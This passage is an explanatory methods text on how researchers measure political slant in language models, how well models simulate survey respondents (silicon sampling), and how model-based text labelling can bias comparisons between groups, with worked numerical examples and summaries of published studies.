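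Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much results on the Political Compass Test depend on the procedure. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the test, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, several of the ten models they tested never picked an answer, and the model that answered most often did so for 76% of the statements. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 95 stated that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore often produces an opinion that the model would not otherwise have given.

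The wording of the question also affected the results. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its score moved further left and further towards the libertarian end. The shift was larger than the gap the website showed between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. Its score always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, so the direction of its slant was more reliable than the size. These models are now old, but researchers should still use several wordings and report the range of results.

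A model can also score near the centre because it is bad at answering questionnaires. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) used four measures of slant: a set of three questionnaires, the similarity of a model's language to that of each party in the US Congress, the politics of its policy proposals, and its tone towards public figures. Chat models leaned left on all four. Base models scored near the centre on the questionnaires but leaned mildly left on the other three measures. Rozado suggests that this is because base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, and random answers average out near the middle.

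### Forced choices and the order of the options

Asking a model to vote is an even cruder test. Népszava's *Balra húznak az AI-modellek* (2026) reports that nearly 20 models "voted" in the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, Germany. Among the models, the Greens came first with 39.5%, and the centre-right CDU and far-right AfD won no seats. The AfD won the real election. A vote records only the first choice, so a slight preference for the Greens counts as much as a strong one, and many models with the same slight preference would produce a landslide.

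Models can also favour an option because of its place in the list. Suppose a model must choose between sides X and Y. It picks X with probability 0.80 when X comes first and 0.40 when X comes second. Log-odds make it possible to separate the two influences:

X first: slant + position effect = ln(0.80/0.20) = +1.39

X second: slant − position effect = ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41

Half the sum of the two results gives a slant of +0.49, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of X. Half the difference gives a position effect of 0.90, which is larger than the slant. A researcher who always listed X first would report odds of 4 to 1 for X, and one who always listed it second would report 1.5 to 1 against it. If the model always printed its most likely answer, it would pick whichever side came first, and the printed answers would show no slant across both orders.

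If a closed model's probabilities are not available, researchers have to estimate them by repeating the question. A hundred runs in each order would give a 95% margin of about 0.32, so the slant could be from 0.17 to 0.81. More runs narrow that margin but do not show whether the slant extends to other questions. Swapping the order also does not correct for the model's other response tendencies, so Bladon and Bent reversed the question as well.

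### Separating avoidance from slant

Suppose a model avoids 80 out of 100 political questions and gives 15 left-wing and 5 right-wing answers to the rest. Left-wing answers make up 75% of the answers it gives, but only 15% of its responses to all 100 questions. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives only one is misleading.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, measured the two separately. They wrote 105 test items on US politics and collected open answers from GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and left-wing and right-wing versions of each that they had trained for comparison. Another model sorted the answers into four levels of agreement plus "prefer not to answer". They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows for some questions being harder than others. Its standard formula for the probability of avoiding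 a question is:

P(avoid) = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's position on the trait being measured, b is the position at which a model has a 50% chance of avoiding the question, and a is how sharply the question separates models. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would allow impossible probabilities.) A second stage estimates the left-right lean from only the remaining answers.

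Wachter and colleagues conclude that the unmodified models often avoided taking political positions rather than showing a bias. Their finding is a good reason to doubt slant scores based on forced answers, but two older models are too few to show that chatbots in general are neutral.

Newer models still often avoid stating a political preference. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express one. By contrast, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that chatbots tend to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for.

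Researchers can also attribute too much to refusals. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked models for voting advice during Japan's 2026 election. When they described a voter without any policy views, GPT-5 Mini refused 55% of the time and recommended the governing conservative party, the LDP, only 4.6% of the time. They attribute the low figure to the refusals. But GPT-5 Mini recommended the LDP in only about 10% of the answers that named a party, while GPT-4o Mini recommended it in 48% of all its answers, so something besides refusal must explain the difference.

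### Paired requests and the developers' own tests

A paired test measures whether a model helps both political sides equally well. The researcher sends the same request from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy. Anthropic uses this method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI asks the model about each topic from five political angles and scores each answer separately.

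| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| What it measures | Five kinds of bias, including personal opinions and one-sided coverage | Equal quality of help, with refusals and counterarguments scored separately |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | Bias about 30% lower in GPT-5 than in earlier models | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude 94–95%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
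| What outsiders can check | Sample prompts and simplified grading instructions | The full prompts and grading instructions |

Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's test, change the grader or add a model, but they can't verify OpenAI's 30% figure. OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political responses.

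Anthropic published its materials, but its comparison was uneven because it tested Claude with a system prompt calling for even-handedness and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Gemini still ranked first. Llama 4's low score also depends partly on which model did the grading. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only called the issue complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude as a grader failed them.

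Paired requests can also miss a slant. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request may still take one side when the user doesn't specify one. The two positions in a pair may also be unequal, for instance if one has much better evidence behind it. A model that represents the evidence accurately would then write a stronger essay for that side and lose points.

### Open writing tasks

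*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) tests what models write when nobody asks them to take a side. It combines 3,916 writing requests extracted from real conversations with 212 political issues. A typical prompt asks for a blog post about AI regulation. A language model then classified each text as entirely for, mostly for, balanced, mostly against, entirely against, or a refusal. A model had a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue fell into the same category. All ten models tested had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. For GPT-4o mini, 111 of these stances were for or against, and 69 were neutral.

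To measure political slant from a model's stances on issues, researchers have to decide which side each issue belongs to. *IssueBench* compared models' stances on 20 issues with the answers of Democratic and Republican voters on a US website. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models were on average 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. However, the website's users chose to take part, and 20 issues cannot represent all of US politics.

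In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), a group led from Chalmers University of Technology, adapted the method for Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 Swedish issues with 77 writing tasks, each in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, and requested about 148,000 texts from six models. They scored the texts from neutral prompts on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for) and compared the scores on 97 of the issues with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

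Most models were near the middle. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons. ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 issues. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. For example, it scored +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03.

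The middle position is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks. Each party's position on an issue was −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored zero on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest positions. All the measured distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, fall within that range. A score of zero can also come from averaging strongly favourable and strongly unfavourable texts.

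The neutral prompts may also have tilted the results. The paper's example prompt asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites an argument in favour. This could explain why no model wrote mostly against any proposal, and why the other five models supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on average) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), two proposals with opposite political leanings. Grok opposed the first (−0.46) and strongly supported the second (+1.92). A habit of agreeing cannot produce that pattern, so the finding about Grok is more convincing than the finding that the others are neutral.

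Bruinsma and colleagues sent their requests through OpenRouter, so unstable routing may have affected individual texts. The requests also didn't include any earlier conversation. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the team plans to test what happens when a chatbot knows the user's history.

### Ratings by people of both parties

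Human raters can judge whether these texts seem slanted. The researcher shows the texts, without the model's name, to people from each party and asks them to rate the slant from −3 (left) to +3 (right). The researcher then averages the ratings within each party and takes the mean of the two averages, so both parties count equally even if more Democrats than Republicans sign up.

The two averages are more informative than their midpoint. If Democrats give a text −0.4 and Republicans give it −1.6, the midpoint is −1.0 and both groups see a left lean. If Democrats give it +1 and Republicans −1, the midpoint is zero, but each group thinks the text favours its opponents. Researchers have found the same reaction to balanced news reports, which they call the hostile media effect.

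Perceived slant is the right measure for a study of public trust in chatbots. It is less suitable for finding errors, because readers may rate an accurate but unwelcome fact as biased and overlook an omission on a subject they know little about. Two-party panels also work poorly in countries such as Sweden, where a researcher would have to decide how much weight to give each of eight parties.

### Slanted compared with what?

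Every slant test depends on a neutral point, and reasonable people can choose different ones. Suppose a model writes 100 texts about a wealth tax, of which 70 are in favour, 10 against and 20 balanced. Its net support is 70% − 10% = +60 points. But when asked to argue for each side, it writes equally good essays for both.

| Standard | Invented reference point | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
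| Public opinion in country A | 75% for, 15% against: +60 | No slant |
| Public opinion in country B | 45% for, 45% against: 0 | Slanted in favour |
| Centre of country B's party politics | Parties average 40% for, 50% against: −10 | Slanted in favour |
| Panel of economists | 85% for, 5% against: +80 | Slanted against |
| Equal treatment of paired requests | Equal quality for both sides | No slant |

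Each standard can be wrong for a given study. Public opinion changes, and the public can be mistaken about facts. The centre of party politics moves when a new party enters parliament. Experts can settle whether a wealth tax would raise money, but not whether it is fair. Equal treatment avoids choosing a centre but can reward a model for presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not.

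Results also depend on the country in real tests. When given no policy views, three of the five models in Miyazaki and Hall's main study recommended Japan's conservative LDP more than any other party, so the models showed no uniform left-wing slant of the kind reported in the United States. When given left-wing views, all five shifted towards recommending the Communist Party, although other parties held similar positions. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to web search, because the Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI crawlers, while major Japanese news outlets block them. A questionnaire given to a model without search could miss such an effect.

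Models can also be tested for whether they favour democratic or authoritarian leaders. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues had eight models answer survey questions about the leaders of 197 countries. The models rated authoritarian leaders unfavourably in English and more favourably in Mandarin. Yet according to Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026), a study by Meta's Oversight Board found chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. These findings can both be true, because a model may give an autocrat a low score when it has to answer a survey question and still decline to write a critical text.

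Researchers should choose a standard that fits the study and state it before they see the results. For a project on Swedish manifestos, the positions of Swedish parties are a more relevant standard than the opinions of American voters.

### Using one model to judge another

People cannot read 148,000 texts, so most large tests use a language model as the judge. If the judge shares the tested model's slant, it will tend to label that model's slanted texts as neutral. Bruinsma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify texts from several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had not finished checking the labels against those of human coders.

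Agreement between judges is only partly reassuring. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models are more consistent, but two models trained on similar text can also agree because they apply the same standard of balance.

A narrower question makes the judge easier to check. "Does this text support a wealth tax?" has a clearer answer than "Is this text biased?", and the researcher can then decide by hand which political side supports the tax. When *IssueBench* compared its judge's labels with human labels, the judge often confused "entirely for" with "mostly for" but almost never mistook support for opposition. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, checked it against three models from other developers, and had two people review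 100 of its decisions.

Rozado's measure of party language partly avoids the problem, because it counts phrases instead of asking a model for an opinion. He tested it on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. But Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget", which would make ordinary prose look left-wing.

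For a smaller study, the researcher can have left-wing and right-wing coders label a few hundred texts, then use those labels to compare the judge's error rates on left-wing and right-wing texts. A difference between the two rates would distort the slant score.

### From a slant score to a research task

Researchers cannot use a slant score to predict whether a model will make mistakes in a particular study. Writing essays about migration, for example, is a different task from labelling sentences about it. A model whose essays favour open borders may still follow a clear coding rule and label a restrictive manifesto correctly. ChatGPT's essays are balanced, but it might label too many opinionated sentences "neutral", which would hide real differences between parties.

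The results for individual issues are more useful than the total because they show where to look for errors. A researcher who plans to use Grok on Swedish texts should hand-code extra examples about migration, crime and gender, and compare them with Grok's labels separately for each party. A model that scores near zero also needs to be checked against a hand-coded sample of the texts the study will use.

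## Judging a study in which the model answers for people

A slant score describes the opinions a model gives when it answers for itself, but in silicon sampling the model has to give other people's opinions, including some its tuning discourages. Anyone judging such a study has to compare the simulated answers with real ones and decide which features of the real answers matter.

### From a description to a simulated respondent

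Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated the 2,012 people who took part in the Singapore round of the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Most studies follow similar steps:

1. They turned each respondent's record into a short description with 14 characteristics, such as age, religion, ethnicity, job and home language.
2. They gave GPT-5.4 the description, a question and the answer options, and told it to answer as that person.
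3. They simulated each respondent 30 times.
4. They pooled the simulated answers and compared them with the real ones.

Researchers usually ask one question per conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Lam and colleagues also tried putting the whole questionnaire into one prompt. This cut the cost from $604 to $302, and the answers matched the real survey at least as well overall.

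The method assumes that the model's answers vary as people's answers do:

P(model gives answer y | description) = P(person gives answer y | description)

If 60% of married Catholic nurses in their forties agree with a statement, a model given that description 100 times should agree about 60 times. If it agreed every time, it would be wrong about the other 40%. This matters because a short description leaves a lot about a person unknown. In Ku's Taiwanese data, a conventional statistical model that used only demographic characteristics predicted 47.0% of answers correctly, barely more than the 46.6% achieved by always guessing the most common answer.

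### The first three studies

Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 short backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and the simulated groups answered in much the same patterns as the real groups. They saw the model as a "complex reflection of the many various patterns of association" between ideas and people, and thought a suitable description could draw out one group's views. Ku points out that they compared groups, not individuals. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before OpenAI tuned its models for chat, so the results may not carry over to current models.

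In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with those of the American public on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. The models' opinions were closer to those of some groups, especially younger and more liberal people, than to those of others.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT on questions about how warmly people feel towards various groups. According to *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the overall results were roughly right, but the answers varied too little. In about 32% of cases, an estimated effect had the wrong sign.

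### Why one description keeps producing one answer

Developers tune a chat model towards the answer that raters or a reward model prefer, but a survey needs the whole range of answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how much of that range is left in GPT-4o. They paired each of 20 Pew questions with five descriptions and ran each of the 100 pairs 50 times. In 57 pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. In 80 pairs, it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

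They also simulated 100 people on each of 100 Pew questions. The total variation distance from the real results averaged 0.46, so on average 46% of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match. For a random sample of 100 real people, the average distance would be at most about 0.08. Using descriptions of the people who had answered each question did not reduce the distance (0.48).

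The distance fell to 0.22 when Jang and colleagues dropped the personas and asked GPT-4o, in a single call, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The model therefore contains better information about public opinion than its role-played answers suggest. But 0.22 is still a large error, and some of these published results may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The method also produces only overall percentages, so it cannot replace a survey meant to show how one answer relates to another.

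To test whether tuning is responsible, Jang and colleagues used artificial tasks, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. They ran five of these on each published stage of OLMo 2. The average distance from the requested split was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. These errors come from artificial tasks, so they don't show how much each stage would change a survey result.

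Llama, Mistral and Qwen models also did worse after tuning. Additional training alone doesn't explain this, because a Qwen model with extra pretraining on code scored 0.168 (lower is better), compared with 0.203 for the ordinary base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned one. The three base models were also unreliable, and each was far off on two of the five tasks.

Raising the temperature, which divides the log-odds between two answers, would not restore enough variety to GPT-4o's answers in the 70–30 task. Its log-odds for A over B were 14.75, while a 70–30 split needs ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The temperature would have to be about 14.75/0.85 = 17, and OpenAI's service allows at most 2. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) similarly reports that post-training flattened differences between cultures, and that raising the temperature as far as 1.0 did not bring them back in two preference-tuned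 models.

Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question between calls worked better, reducing the distance for GPT-4o's simulated people from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones. But the added variety comes from the model's sensitivity to wording, which is an odd substitute for differences between people.

### Do newer models vary more?

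GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models differ from one another. Jang and colleagues ran the five artificial tasks on several of them. The average distance was 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.35 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.29 for GPT-5.4. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%.

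GPT-5.4's better score did not carry over to the Singapore survey, where Lam and colleagues found that the standard deviation of its answers, a measure of spread, was on average only 23–24% of the human figure. On eight of the 27 questions, practically every simulated person gave the same answer. Some of these questions concerned acts such as theft, which most people condemn. But practically all the simulated people also agreed that immigration gives people from poor countries a better living, a statement that divided real Singaporeans.

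The simulated Singaporeans were also more favourable to immigration than real respondents on most of the questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 is most favourable, real respondents averaged 0.52 on whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees. The simulated ones averaged 1.76 when asked each question separately and 1.30 when asked all of them at once. The comparison cannot show whether this tilt comes from tuning or from pretraining text about other countries.

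Models' answers often vary less than people's, but not always. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans. On whether vaccines are safe, GPT-5.4-mini's answers had about a quarter of the human variance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 1.64 times the human variance.

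Conventional statistical models can also produce answers that vary too little, because a good guess for each person tends to be a typical answer. In Ku's test, a conventional model's answers had 72% of the standard deviation of human answers, and those of the best two language models had about 85%. But Ku's prompts to the language models included the real overall percentages for each question, which probably helped them.

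### A correct average from the wrong answers

An invented example shows why a matching average is weak evidence. People and a model answer the same question on a three-point scale:

| | Disagree (1) | Neither (2) | Agree (3) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Model | 5% | 90% | 5% | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The means are identical, but the total variation distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25) = 0.50. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Only answers of 1 or 3 contribute to it, so it is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.6 for the people and 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 for the model. A study of polarisation would find a divided public in the people's answers and almost no division in the model's.

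The missing variance also affects the statistics researchers report. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the mean is 0.024 for the people and 0.010 for the model, so the simulated survey looks more precise. A 0.1-point difference between two groups on this scale would be 0.13 standard deviations with the human spread and 0.32 with the model's. Simulating more people would shrink the standard error further without correcting the distribution.

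A model that gives only one answer per description can also exaggerate or hide differences between groups. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy. If the model always gives each group's majority answer, simulated support is 100% and 0%, and the 10-point gap grows to 100 points. If the real figures are 70% and 55%, both simulated groups support the policy unanimously, and the 15-point gap disappears. Researchers therefore can't correct such results by assuming that the model always overstates or always understates differences.

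### Totals, individuals and relations

A simulated survey can match a real one in three ways, and which one matters depends on the study. An opinion poll needs the right total for each group. Filling in an answer that a respondent skipped requires predicting what that person would have said. To study whether people who distrust the government also distrust vaccines, researchers need the right relations between answers.

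A simulation can match human data on one measure and fail on another. If 50 of 100 people say yes to a question, a model that reverses every answer gets the total right but every individual wrong. If it also reverses every answer to a second evenly split question, it preserves the relation between the two sets of answers. A model that instead shuffles the answers to the second question among the respondents keeps both totals but loses the relation between them.

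Tests published in 2026 found such mismatches. When Huang and Lee rewrote their prompts as formal survey records, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety scored higher for agreement with individuals, but its totals moved further from the real ones. Its squared errors did not shrink. The agreement score, a version of Cohen's kappa, can rise just because the predictions are more spread out.

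The choice of model also affected the direction of the error. In the real survey, 70% of respondents agreed that vaccines are safe and 4% disagreed. Every respondent simulated by GPT-5.4-mini agreed, while 34% of those simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed. All three models made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. On the five-point scale, Claude's errors averaged 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. A researcher using any of the three would have reported a distorted gap between the parties, although two vaccine questions are too few to show that this happens on other subjects.

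Choi and colleagues measured all three kinds of match on a South Korean survey about true and false COVID-19 claims. They scored how well each respondent told true claims from false ones, then compared the simulated scores with the real ones.

| Method | Relations with 12 personal characteristics (1 is perfect) | Distance between overall distributions (0 is perfect) | Correlation with the same individuals (1 is perfect) |
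|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time, no examples | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All questions at once, no examples | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| All questions at once, with five real respondents as examples | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Small model tuned on 74 real respondents, with an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Adding five real respondents to the all-at-once prompt greatly improved the totals but did not improve the relations. Asking one question at a time gave much better relations than that prompt but worse totals. The tuned model scored best on all three measures, so they can improve together. However, its correlation of 0.37 is still poor for predicting individuals, and its accuracy varied between demographic groups.

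Simulations also reproduced the relations between answers poorly in Singapore. Lam and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of answers was related among real respondents and among simulated ones. For immigration, the two sets of figures correlated at only 0.28 when the questions were asked separately and 0.42 when they were asked in a single prompt. The simulated relations between immigration attitudes were too weak on average, and those between moral attitudes were slightly too strong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which neither personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

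Simulated respondents can still be a poor match for real people after their totals are corrected. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* compares people by their answers to 100 questions. Its score measures how far the hardest-to-match real people are from their nearest simulated counterpart, relative to the distances between real people. A second human sample scores 1.00, and higher scores mean a worse match. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey. They still scored between 1.13 and 1.15 after a correction that made their totals for each question match the human ones.

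A simple statistical model that reproduced the totals and the pairwise correlations scored 1.04, but it had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the same people. Adding more simulated respondents improved the scores only slowly, and three open-weight models still scored above 1 with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for simulation comes from experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 US survey experiments with 469 measured effects and almost 120,000 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans in each condition, and used the difference between two conditions' average answers as the predicted effect. These predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects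 (Ku gives the adjusted correlation as 0.91) and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people.

The correlations stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation does not explain the result. The correlations were lower for 15 much larger studies, each testing many treatments, but were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

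A model can predict an effect well even when it gets the level of opinion wrong, because an error that affects both conditions equally cancels out. Suppose a message really raises support for a policy from 50% to 52%, and the model predicts a rise from 70% to 74%. The model is wrong by at least 20 points in each condition but correctly predicts that the message raises support.

The model also predicts twice the real effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. Doubling every prediction leaves its correlation with the real effects unchanged, so correlation cannot reveal this error. The error matters when researchers use a simulation to decide how many participants to recruit. The number they need is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a study planned around a doubled effect would recruit about a quarter of the people it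 needs.

Predictions are also weaker for effects that differ between groups. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome of published field experiments about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender or set outside the West. So a prediction that a message works on average is better supported than a prediction that it works on women but not men.

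### Agents built from long interviews

Richer descriptions also help. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and predicted that person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent their own answers are.

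| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic description | 60.4% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic description, which most silicon samples use, barely improved on guessing the most common answer. The interviews and survey answers helped much more, and they roughly halved most of the measured distortions, including missing variance and exaggerated relations between attitudes. They did not help in economic games with real money, where the simulated people still acted more rationally than the participants.

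Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports an earlier figure of 85% for this work. That figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers that were correct. On the same scale, the new result is 92% (72.8/79.5), but guessing the most common answer would score 75% (59.3/79.5). A study that reports only the relative figure should also give the score for guessing.

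The model's result is less impressive when compared with conventional methods. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers, without any interviews, reached 72.6%. But the language model needs no such training on the question it predicts, so once researchers have recruited and interviewed people, they could use it to predict those people's answers to new questions.

### Uses that survive, and uses that need people

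Simulation is most useful when real people will be asked later, because a wrong answer then does little harm. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* lists pilot studies and cheap tests of assumptions among the uses, and Lam and colleagues accept it for generating hypotheses and testing the wording of a survey. A team with 50 possible messages and money to test five could simulate responses to all 50, since choosing the five to test requires only a good ranking. If the simulation ranks them badly, the experiment with real participants will show weak effects, and the team will have lost time without publishing a false result.

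Even in a pilot, researchers can't use simulated answers to tell whether people will answer a question differently from one another. Dropping every question on which the simulated Singaporeans were unanimous would have removed some that divided real Singaporeans. Using simulated answers to estimate how many participants a study needs is also risky, for the reasons given above.

Studies need human data when their conclusion is about how many people hold a view, how divided they are or which opinions go together, especially on subjects that developers treat as sensitive. In Ku's test, the language models' figure on Taiwan's sovereignty was 23%, compared with 56% for a conventional model trained on real respondents. Ku suspects that safety tuning made the language models hedge. Ku also tested copies of the models with much of that tuning removed, and the effect differed widely between model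 families. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls silicon sampling unreliable and focuses on using predictions without replacing people, which requires some real answers to the same questions.

A reviewer can ask for a few inexpensive checks. Repeating about 20 description-and-question pairs 50 times each shows whether the model ever varies its answer. The paper should report the spread of answers as well as the averages, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple regression and of always guessing the most common answer. If the paper draws conclusions about how answers relate to each other, it should also test those relations on real respondents, within each group it compares.

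The researchers should also have fixed the model, prompt and settings before seeing the results. Choi and colleagues cite a test by Cummins in which 252 plausible ways to set up a simulation led to strikingly different conclusions. A team that tried many setups and reported the one closest to a published poll has shown only that one of them could match that poll. To learn whether that setup works on anything else, the team would have to run it unchanged on a survey they hadn't used to choose it.

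## Judging a study in which the model labels texts

A model that labels texts has to apply one rule equally well to every group in the comparison, but it does not have to reproduce a population's range of opinions. Papers usually defend a model's labels with a single overall rate of agreement with human labels, which does not show which group's texts the model mislabels.

### A false difference at 87% accuracy

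Suppose a researcher uses a model to find out which of two parties gives hostile speeches more often. Each party has given 1,000 speeches, of which 30% are hostile. The model correctly labels 80% of each party's hostile speeches. It also wrongly labels as hostile 5% of party A's other speeches and 15% of party B's, perhaps because party B talks more about violent crime.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
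| Hostile speeches the model finds | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Other speeches it wrongly flags | 35 of 700 | 105 of 700 |
| Reported share of hostile speeches | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| Correct labels | 90.5% | 83.5% |

The researcher would report a gap of 7 percentage points that does not exist. The usual significance test divides the gap by its standard error, which depends on the overall share of flagged speeches (31%) and the number of speeches:

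z = 0.07 / √(0.31 × 0.69 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 3.4

Values above 1.96 count as significant at the 5% level. Across both parties, 87% of the labels are correct, and the overall share of 31% is almost exactly right, so the researcher would not notice a problem from either figure.

More speeches make the false result look more certain, because z grows with the square root of the number of speeches. With 100 speeches per party, z is about 1.1 and the researcher would find no significant difference. With 10,000 per party, z is 10.7 and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.7 to 8.3 points, although the true difference is zero. The interval accounts only for random error from sampling speeches, and a larger sample does not stop the model from flagging party B too often.

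The reported share follows from a short formula, which *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies to rule-breaking posts on online platforms:

reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-flag rate

If the detection rate and the false-flag rate are each the same for both parties, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two rates. A model that flags 80% of hostile speeches and 10% of the others therefore shrinks every gap to 70% of its true size. If the true shares of hostile speeches were 25% and 35%, this model would report 27.5% and 34.5%, with 87% of its labels correct. These are the same figures as before, so they are consistent with either a real gap of 10 points or no gap. The researcher needs each party's error rates to tell the two cases apart.

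A model that labels texts more accurately can lead to a worse estimate of an effect. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records and three annotators who marked whether each record mentioned a bad reaction to a drug. The drug's true effect was 1.0 in log-odds. The closest estimate, 0.62, came from the labels of an annotator with 85% accuracy and purely random errors. The other two annotators were about 94% accurate but missed reactions mainly in one group of patients, and their labels led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

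### The party's name as a clue

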